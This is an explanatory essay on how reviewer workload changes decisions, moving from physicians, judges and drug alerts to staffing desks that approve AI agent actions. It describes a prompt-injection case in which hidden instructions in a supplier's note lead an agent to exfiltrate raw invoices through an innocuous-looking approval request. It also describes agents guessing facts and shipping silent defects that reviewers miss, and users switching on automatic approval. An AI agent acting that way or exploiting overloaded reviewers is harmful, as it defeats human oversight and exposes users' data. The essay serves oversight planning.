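Physicians generally take the next patient from a board that shows each patient's complaint, urgency and waiting time, so they have little room to choose easy patients when they are busy. Handel and colleagues compared each physician's busier moments with the same physician's quieter ones, adjusting for the patient's complaint and urgency, the time of day, the day of the week and the stage of the shift.

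Physicians ordered 9% more diagnostic tests per set of orders when their workload was in the top fifth than when it was in the bottom fifth. They ordered about 18% more of the 25 most common tests and 17% fewer of the others, while their medication orders did not change. They also spent 23% less time editing each patient's notes.

The researchers explain this with a model in which a physician can learn about a patient by thinking or by testing. Each thought or test halves the range of possible conditions. A heavier workload makes thinking harder but not testing, so a busy physician thinks less and tests more. The extra tests don't fully make up for the lost thinking, so she knows less about the patient. Admission to hospital protects the patient against a wrong diagnosis, so she has more reason to admit the patient when she knows less. In the model, the best level of admission after n thoughts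 and tests is 2^−(n+3), which doubles with each thought or test she leaves out.

The evidence on tests fits the model well, and it is the strongest part of the study because Handel and colleagues measured load at the moment of each order. A standard set of tests is easy for the physician to choose, although it makes work for nurses and laboratories. However, the measured loss of precision was small. The researchers estimated that when load rose by one standard deviation, a physician's first tests narrowed down the possible diagnoses 2% less. By their calculation, this increased the number of plausible diagnoses remaining by less than 1%.

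### Whether load also fills hospital beds

The effect on admissions was much larger. Physicians were 28% more likely to admit a patient when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. Since physicians admitted 24% of patients overall, that is a rise from roughly 21% to 27%.

This estimate is less reliable than the one for tests because it uses the physician's highest load at any point in the patient's visit. Load is more likely to reach a high peak during a longer visit. If admitted patients have longer visits, their physicians' peak loads will be higher even if load has no effect on the decision to admit.

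A small difference in peak load would be enough to produce the result this way, since the estimated effect is equivalent to a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations between patients admitted and patients sent home. If load varied independently from one action to the next, the peak over five actions would exceed the peak over three by about 0.3 standard deviations. Load actually changes gradually, which makes the gap smaller, and the researchers removed some of it by adjusting for how late in the shift the physician dealt with the patient. Even so, the true effect on admissions could be well below 28%.

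The effort argument also explains admissions less well than it explains tests, because nobody measured whether admitting a patient takes the physician less work than sending the patient home. Physicians may instead admit patients because admission is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

Handel and colleagues found no sign that patients did worse when their physician was busy. About 4% returned to hospital as inpatients within 30 days, and the physician's load had no measurable effect on this rate. The estimate does not rule out a rise of up to about 0.3 percentage points per standard deviation of load. Too few patients died to draw any conclusion about mortality.

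The additional patients admitted under high load seem to have been healthier than most inpatients. They were about half as likely to have the second-highest urgency score, and they had fewer abnormal vital signs. This suggests that busy physicians admitted more patients unnecessarily. But the sickest patients may pass through the emergency department quickly. If so, high peak load would be associated with milder cases because it is associated with longer visits.

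If high load causes physicians to order more tests and admit more patients, a hospital could reduce both without hiring anyone. Handel and colleagues simulated sending each new patient to the physician on duty with the lowest load. The average number of tests per patient fell from 4.6 to 3.8, and admissions fell from 23.8% to 22.2%. The simulation relies on the peak-load estimates, so the actual reductions would probably be smaller.

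### Appeals courts during a surge of immigration cases

Before anyone tested the idea, American judges had suspected for decades that crowded appeals courts let more rulings stand. One of them, Ruggero Aldisert, warned in 1997 that a reversal takes longer because the court must research and write an opinion.

Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a good test of how reviewers respond to overload in the surge of immigration appeals after the attacks of September 2001. In early 2002, the US Justice Department began to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases by deciding them much faster. Many of the people who lost took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West. The two courts' caseloads rose by more than 40%.

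Huang studied civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts or copyright, rather than the immigration cases. The civil appeals came from trial courts that the surge had bypassed, so their quality had no obvious reason to change. Three years into the surge, the share in which the appeals court undid at least part of the earlier ruling had fallen by about four percentage points in both circuits, from about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth, a drop of roughly a third. Rates in the other nine regional courts he studied stayed flat.

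An earlier shortage of judges in the Second Circuit supports the same conclusion. By early 1998, five of its 13 judgeships were vacant. Reversals fell as the vacancies accumulated and recovered after the Senate filled four of them later that year. The departures and the new appointments both raised the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, so politics is unlikely to explain why reversals fell and then rose.

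Only two courts were affected, so something else peculiar to them could also have contributed. Shay Lavie's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* found that the same two courts reacted differently. The Second Circuit reversed fewer rulings and took longer to decide, while judges in the Ninth wrote fewer dissents. Dissents are optional extra work, so writing fewer of them also fits the effort argument. But overloaded reviewers evidently have several ways to save time, so we can't tell from the easiest decision alone how much of the pressure will affect the outcome.

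### Israeli judges with fewer cases

If heavy caseloads push judges towards easy decisions, lighter caseloads should make those decisions less common. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars, who can decide small civil cases, in two of its six magistrates' court districts. Officials chose those districts because their main courthouses suited evening hearings, not because of the judges' performance. New civil cases per judge fell by 12% in one district and 16% in the other.

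*Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) sampled 2,085 small claims that the courts resolved in 2011 or 2014. It left out cases decided by the new registrars, so the results show how the existing judges reacted.

| | Districts with new registrars, 2011 | The same, 2014 | Other districts, 2011 | The same, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ruled on the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
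| Parties settled | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Summary judgment | 16% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Claimant won in full | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

The judges used the relief to rule on more cases themselves, and their average ruling grew from 1.4 pages to 2.5.

The effect is surprisingly large for a modest cut in caseload. A judge whose cases fall from 100 to 86 has about 16% more time for each. If she also raises the share of full rulings from 20% to 42%, she can fit the work into the same hours only if a full ruling takes less than about 1.9 times as long as closing a case any other way. Many full rulings probably take longer than that. The judges may have spent much of the time this freed on small claims, or something else may have changed in those two districts.

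Engel and Weinshall found the same effect on full rulings among judges who were active both before and after the change, so new judges with different habits don't explain it. The fall in settlements is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for similarities among cases from the same district.

Claimants did better, but this doesn't prove that the decisions became more accurate. A settlement usually gives the claimant part of the claim, whereas a ruling can award all of it, so when more cases end in rulings, more claimants win in full. The share of claimants who won at least something did not change significantly. Only two cases in the sample went to appeal, too few to show whether the judges were right more often.

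### Drug warnings that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a new prescription may interact badly with another drug. Doctors override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts such as these, according to rates cited in the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. People often blame "alert fatigue", in which doctors stop reading warnings because they see too many.

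An override rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether a doctor was careless. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, of which 30 justify a different prescription. A doctor who reads every warning and always judges correctly overrides 70% of them. The hospital then adds 500 warnings about minor interactions, of which 10 justify a change. The same doctor, working just as carefully, now overrides 560 of the 600, or 93%.

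A doctor can override a warning and still follow its advice. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 33% of the overrides, doctors gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% that they would adjust the dose. Some may have picked these reasons just to close the window, but those who meant them had taken the warning seriously.

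A better measure is whether a second expert would have changed the prescription. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. One pair of blood thinners produced half of all the alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed some of the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2%. Most overrides therefore seem reasonable, but if the reviewed ones were typical, pharmacists would have recommended a change in about 1,100 of the roughly 34,000 overrides.

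These override rates don't show what happens when the number of alerts changes. At one hospital, the number rose about sixfold after a change of records system, and doctors' acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. The extra alerts may not have caused this fall, because an acceptance rate of exactly 100% suggests that the old software may not have let doctors override the most severe alerts at all. If the new software did, acceptance would have fallen even with no increase in alerts.

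The design of alert software can greatly affect how often doctors accept its alerts. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two other hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted the most severe interaction alerts 100% of the time where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% of the time where it didn't.

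A new records system can also bring a different set of rules. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a Boston hospital network whose own committee had reviewed and approved about 5,000 interaction rules. A hospital that replaces such a list with a less selective one gets more warnings, and they are less relevant. The switch can also cause temporary problems. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* cites a health system where reports about the safety of children's medication rose fivefold after a software change and returned to normal within three months.

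The fall from 100% to 8.4% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of alert volume. A hospital could isolate that effect by switching off minor alerts for randomly chosen doctors, keeping the design of severe alerts unchanged, and comparing how those doctors and the others respond to severe alerts.

One warning described in the review of computerized alerts was nearly impossible to bypass and caused clinically important delays in treatment, so making every warning impossible to override would not solve the problem.

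### When the easy decision is the right one

Taking the easy decision saves time that a reviewer can spend on other cases. Looking more closely at a case is worthwhile if

q × d × L > λ × t

where q is the chance that the easy decision is wrong, d is the chance that a closer look would reveal this, L is the harm it would prevent, t is the time it takes and λ is the value of each minute elsewhere. As load raises λ, a sensible reviewer stops looking closely at the cases where she expects to prevent the least harm per minute.

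Suppose three of every 100 drug warnings flag a prescription that needs changing, and each warning takes two minutes to check. Checking all 100 takes 200 minutes, or about 67 minutes for each error prevented. If two of the three errors are among the 20 warnings about the frailest patients, a busy doctor can check only those in 40 minutes, or 20 minutes per error. This saves 160 minutes but misses one error. Overriding every warning without reading it saves another 40 minutes but misses all three errors.

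A reviewer's easy decision can also be expensive for other people. An emergency physician who admits a patient to be safe doesn't pay for the bed, and a patent examiner who grants a doubtful patent doesn't pay for the lawsuit. In such jobs, reviewers may make the easy decision more often than is best overall, even if each manages their own time well. A later check can limit the damage, but the US Supreme Court hears only about 80 cases a year, so a wrong ruling that an appeals court lets stand is almost always final.

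Huang argues that overloaded appeals judges may be right to defer to trial judges. Suppose a trial judge decides 85% of disputed questions correctly, while an appeals judge gets 90% right with plenty of time but only 80% right in a hurry. If their mistakes are independent, a hurried appeals judge who disagrees with the trial judge is more likely to be wrong. Letting the ruling stand is then her better option, although the share of correct outcomes falls from 90% to 85%. If her court ordered her to follow her own view as often as before without giving her more time, the share would fall to 80%.

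## Planning how many AI agent actions a person can review

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. Many stop before a consequential step and ask a person to approve it. That person may be a user in the middle of other work, or one of several employees at a desk that reviews requests from many agents. In both cases, someone has to decide how many requests one person can judge well. Researchers have hardly begun to measure this, so anyone planning a review desk has to rely on findings from older fields such as radiology.

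*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that is hard to judge. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is a permitted recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

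### How an approval differs from a scan or a claim

Approving an agent's action often takes seconds. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds when they saw only a short description of the action, and 39 seconds when they also saw a log of the agent's earlier steps. Breast screening is a better guide to such short decisions than patent examination, because English mammogram readers take about a minute per woman, while patent examiners spend 19 hours on an application. The patent studies still support the general point that people check less when they have less time, but they can't show what happens when a decision is cut from 30 seconds to 20.

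Most agent requests are harmless. This is another reason breast screening, where only about 1% of women have cancer, is a better comparison than parole and disability hearings, where judges refuse a large share of cases. Mammogram readers demanded more evidence before flagging a case as a run of mostly normal cases went on. People who approve agent requests may well likewise demand more evidence before refusing one as they go on.

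Requests to approve an agent's action often interrupt other work. A programmer may get one while writing something else, whereas radiologists sit down to read a batch of scans. Studies of long sessions apply less to the programmer, who rarely judges 200 requests in a row. Drug warnings are a closer match because they also interrupt doctors, who override most of them, usually with good reason. A staffed review desk is more like a screening centre, so the studies of long sessions apply better there.

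If a reviewer doesn't notice that an agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person, the company may find out late or never, whereas a missed breast cancer usually comes to light within a few years. This difference doesn't change how workload affects a reviewer, so it doesn't make the older findings less applicable. But it means a company can't measure its reviewers' errors as some radiology studies did, by counting the ones colleagues noticed later.

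Finally, the evidence a reviewer needs may lie outside the request. A mammogram contains most of what its reader needs, but in the invoice example the decisive fact is several steps earlier. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can see those steps, so findings on reading speed apply less to a prompt that shows only the next action. An attacker may also have designed the request to look routine, which is a problem in airport screening but not in radiology.

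### What researchers have measured so far

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The last two columns of the table show sensitivity and decision threshold, calculated from the published rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
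|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16 s | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 23 s | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 s | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 33 s | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 |

With more information, people became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and also more willing to refuse. They also took longer, but the researchers varied the information, not the time allowed, so the study doesn't show what a time limit would do. Arranging the facts around the action's effect seemed to both save time and prevent misses, but after adjustment the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 fewer to 4 more misses per 100 harmful requests. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study also doesn't show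 how they would do after many more.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent guessed the price of a child's ticket, and only three of those users noticed.

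The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People judged 57% of answers correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 77% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Judging by their comments, several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

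The final study compared a new interface, built around the list, with the standard one. People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. But their confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, so a manager who looked only at speed and confidence would have considered it a clear success.

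*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and misread it in five of those. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, and nobody assigned participants to work slowly or quickly, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

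None of these experiments varied how many cases a person had to review. The closest evidence comes from observations of real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. The researchers think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because the people who became most lenient also cut their comments most.

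That pattern would also appear if the code had improved, since better code gets more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the period. The time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is mostly waiting time and so is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading. The study therefore shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they became less accurate.

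Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, because users who had no problems had nothing to report. But they do show that users may stop reading prompts if a plan gives them hundreds to review.

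### Forty requests an hour

Suppose a company's agents send 40 requests an hour to a review desk, and each takes three minutes to review. Three minutes is far longer than decisions took in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and somewhat shorter than they took in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, so it suits requests where the reviewer has to look through the agent's earlier steps.

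The requests create 120 minutes of work every hour. Each reviewer is available for 45 minutes in the hour and spends the rest on breaks, questions and records. Three reviewers therefore provide 135 minutes and are busy for 89% of that time. Four provide 180 minutes and are busy for 67% of it.

Three reviewers would be enough if a request arrived exactly every 90 seconds, but in practice requests bunch together. If ten extra requests arrive at once, they add 30 minutes of work. Three reviewers have only 15 spare minutes an hour between them, so they need two hours to clear the backlog, while later requests wait. Four reviewers have 60 spare minutes and clear it in half an hour. As the workload approaches the reviewers' capacity, each burst takes longer to clear. At 45 requests an hour, three reviewers would have no spare time, and the queue would never settle at a steady length.

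The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, gives the average wait. It assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady rate and that review times vary widely. The calculation counts each three-minute review as four minutes to allow for the 15 minutes of each hour when the reviewer is unavailable.

| Reviewers | Minutes per review | Share of available time in use | Average wait before review starts |
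|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 89% | 9.6 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 1.1 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 59% | 0.8 minutes |

With three reviewers, two more requests an hour would raise the average wait from about 10 minutes to 18. Real waits could be longer, because several agents often start work at the same time and their requests arrive together.

Cutting each review to two minutes shortens the queue slightly more than hiring a fourth reviewer, and it adds nothing to wages. Managers would see the benefit the same day, but they would notice any rise in missed harmful requests only if they had set up a way to measure it.

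### What hurrying might cost

The desk receives 320 requests in an eight-hour day. If 1% are harmful and reviewers miss 10% of those, 0.32 harmful requests get through each day, or 80 in a year of 250 working days. The table shows how many would get through if two-minute reviews multiplied the misses.

| Misses multiplied by | Misses per day | Misses per year | Study that suggests the multiplier |
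|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 80 | English breast screening trial |
| 2 | 0.64 | 160 | Neuroradiology error rates by shift volume |
| 2.7 | 0.86 | 216 | CT scans at double speed |

All three multipliers are weakly supported. In the English trial, reversing the order of a batch did not change the number of cancers detected, but nobody asked the readers to hurry. The multiplier of 2 comes from neuroradiologists whose odds of making an error were 1.94 times as high on their heaviest shifts as on their lightest. That comparison is based on cases per shift, not time per case, and the better-matched study of the same hospital found an odds ratio of only 1.27. The multiplier of 2.7 comes from five radiologists who had to work at twice their normal speed, whereas the desk would cut its reviewing time by a third.

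The drift-diffusion model gives another rough figure. In that model, if a reviewer who gets 10% of cases wrong cuts her average time by a third, she gets about 15% wrong, a multiplier of 1.5. Nobody has checked whether the model fits people who approve agent actions, so this figure is no more reliable than the others.

Whether the fourth reviewer is worth hiring depends on the multiplier. Suppose she costs $100,000 a year and hiring her lets everyone keep to three minutes. If hurrying would double the misses (a multiplier of 2), she prevents 80 a year, and hiring her pays off if the average miss does more than $1,250 of harm. With a multiplier of 2.7, she prevents 136, and the break-even point falls to about $735. With a multiplier of 1, hurrying causes no extra misses, so hiring her only shortens the queue.

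The 10% miss rate is also an assumption, and it looks optimistic compared with the results of the available studies. People missed 24% to 55% of harmful requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 46% of wrong answers in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and 61% of silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. In Anthropic's test with a plainly dangerous command, 86% of users failed to refuse it. None of these people were trained reviewers at a dedicated desk, who might do better. But half of the requests in the Hossain experiment were harmful, and people may be less watchful when only one in 100 is.

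If the true miss rate is that high, improving what reviewers see could matter more than adding staff. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, replacing the short description with their best interface would reduce the desk's misses from 1.8 a day to 0.8. But reviewers would also delay people's work more often, by refusing 45 harmless requests a day instead of 26.

### If reviewers have a capacity

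The multipliers treat the hundredth request of the day like the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, proposes a model in which reviewers are reliable up to a certain number of requests and then decline. The chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action at position ℓ in the sequence is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every problem up to the capacity of C requests. Each request beyond C lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20% at C + 40 requests.

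Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%, because the reviewer was exhausted less of the time.

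This result follows from the shape of the curve, which Turan assumed instead of fitting to data from people. Turan acknowledges that the simulation can't show that real reviewers decline this way. The assumed capacity makes a great difference to the review desk. The next table applies Turan's formula to the desk's 320 daily requests, assuming that the harmful ones are spread evenly over the day.

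| Capacity C | Misses with three reviewers (107 requests each) | Misses with four reviewers (80 requests each) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47% | 36% |
| 50 | 28% | 12% |
| 107 or more | 0% | 0% |

The fourth reviewer prevents more than half of the misses at a capacity of 50, even if nobody hurries, but prevents none at a capacity of 107 or more.

The assumed decline in Turan's model also looks very steep compared with the evidence from people. Over a run of 300 cases, the share of cancers that Norwegian mammogram readers flagged fell by about 0.02 percentage points per case, roughly a hundredth of the model's rate. Untrained users facing constant interruptions may tire much faster than radiologists, but nobody has measured their decline.

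Turan's argument for reviewing fewer actions can still hold without the steep curve, because a shorter queue also leaves more time for each request. Suppose software approves half of the desk's requests without review, including 5% of all harmful ones. Two reviewers can then handle the rest at three minutes each, which takes 67% of their available time. The software approves about 0.16 harmful requests a day and the reviewers miss 0.30, for a total of 0.46. Without the software, four unhurried reviewers would miss 0.32, and three hurried ones would miss 0.64 if hurrying doubles misses. In that case, using the software lets through fewer harmful requests than hurrying does, as long as the software approves less than about 11% of all harmful requests.

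The number of requests that need a person may depend on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose the first system would need about a third more reviewing, so it should measure how much review a system needs before hiring reviewers.

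### Replacing borrowed numbers with local ones

A company can estimate its own miss rate with seeded test cases. It alters some real requests so that approving them would do harm, then adds them to the queue at random. The software must block a test action even if the reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends blocked tests of this kind, along with records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. The records are easier to collect, but they are ambiguous in the same way as the approval rates in the study by Yu and colleagues.

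To find out whether time per request matters, the company has to assign it at random. At the start of each half-day, it could randomly give some reviewers two minutes per request and the others three. A separate random draw could give some reviewers a larger share of the queue than others over the same hours. The draws must be separate because otherwise the reviewers with less time per request would also have more requests.

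For each group, the company should then divide the number of test cases missed by the number received, to avoid size-biased sampling. It should also have someone recheck a sample of refusals, because reviewers who refuse nearly everything will catch nearly every test case.

The number of test cases needed depends on how large a difference the company wants to detect. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

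| Miss rates to tell apart | Seeded cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 27% | About 80 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 12.7% | About 2,200 |

If the desk inserts eight test cases a day, it adds 2.5% to the workload and takes 50 working days to collect the 400 cases it needs to detect a doubling. At that rate, it would take more than two years to detect an increase of 27%, the size suggested by the matched neuroradiology study. If the desk relied on genuine harmful requests instead, and 1% of requests were harmful, it would need 40,000 requests to collect 400 harmful ones, and someone would have to identify them.

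These sample sizes assume that the cases are independent. If the same three or four people judge all of them, the company needs a larger sample, and the results apply only to those people. The miss rate also depends on how hard the cases are. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so a company could get almost any miss rate by choosing easy or hard tests. Randomly assigning cases from the same pool to each group keeps the comparison fair, but the miss rate will be realistic only if the tests resemble the harm that agents cause in practice.

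Test cases can also change the behaviour they measure. Adding eight a day would more than triple the number of harmful requests in the example, which might make reviewers more watchful. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain. If the effect is real and fades that fast, occasional tests would do little to keep people alert or to distort the measurement.

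Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a missed test case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is too little evidence for this, because a reviewer who misses only 10% of harmful requests still has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten tests. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but warn that employers could use these records to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also lengthen their recorded review times by leaving requests open without reading them.

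### Caps on the number of cases

The simplest way to protect reviewers from overload is a fixed limit. The best-known American example is the federal limit for people who screen cervical smears for signs of cancer. Each person may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours. For anyone who screens for less than eight hours, the limit is 12.5 slides per hour worked, or nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories may not use the 100-slide maximum as a target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on checks of that person's work, and reassess it at least every six months.

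The evidence doesn't establish that accuracy begins to suffer at 100 slides a day. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology reviewed research on screening in which a computer picks out the parts of a slide to examine. It concluded that the existing limits for this work were extremely high and might lead screeners to miss more abnormal slides, and it recommended that laboratories average fewer than 70 slides a day. That advice shows that a legal maximum can stay in place while the work it governs changes, though not that 100 is too many when a screener examines whole slides without a computer's help.

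A single number would suit agent approvals even less well, because the time per request can vary so much. A hundred requests take 27 minutes at 16 seconds each, but five hours at three minutes each. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues propose a more flexible limit. Each organisation would set a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

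Reid and colleagues give no figure for the maximum, which is sensible given how little is known. They recommend testing reviewers with planted errors and comparing what they catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time. An organisation could use the result to set a limit and adjust it later, much as the cytology rules require for each screener.

A cap on daily reviews protects the company only if the excess requests wait until someone has time to read them. Suppose the review desk caps each person at 80 requests a day but has only three people to handle 320. They review 240 and miss 0.24 harmful ones. If the agents go ahead with the other 80 unreviewed, another 0.8 harmful actions get through, for a total of 1.04 a day. That is worse than the 0.86 from hurrying through all 320, even with the highest of the three multipliers.
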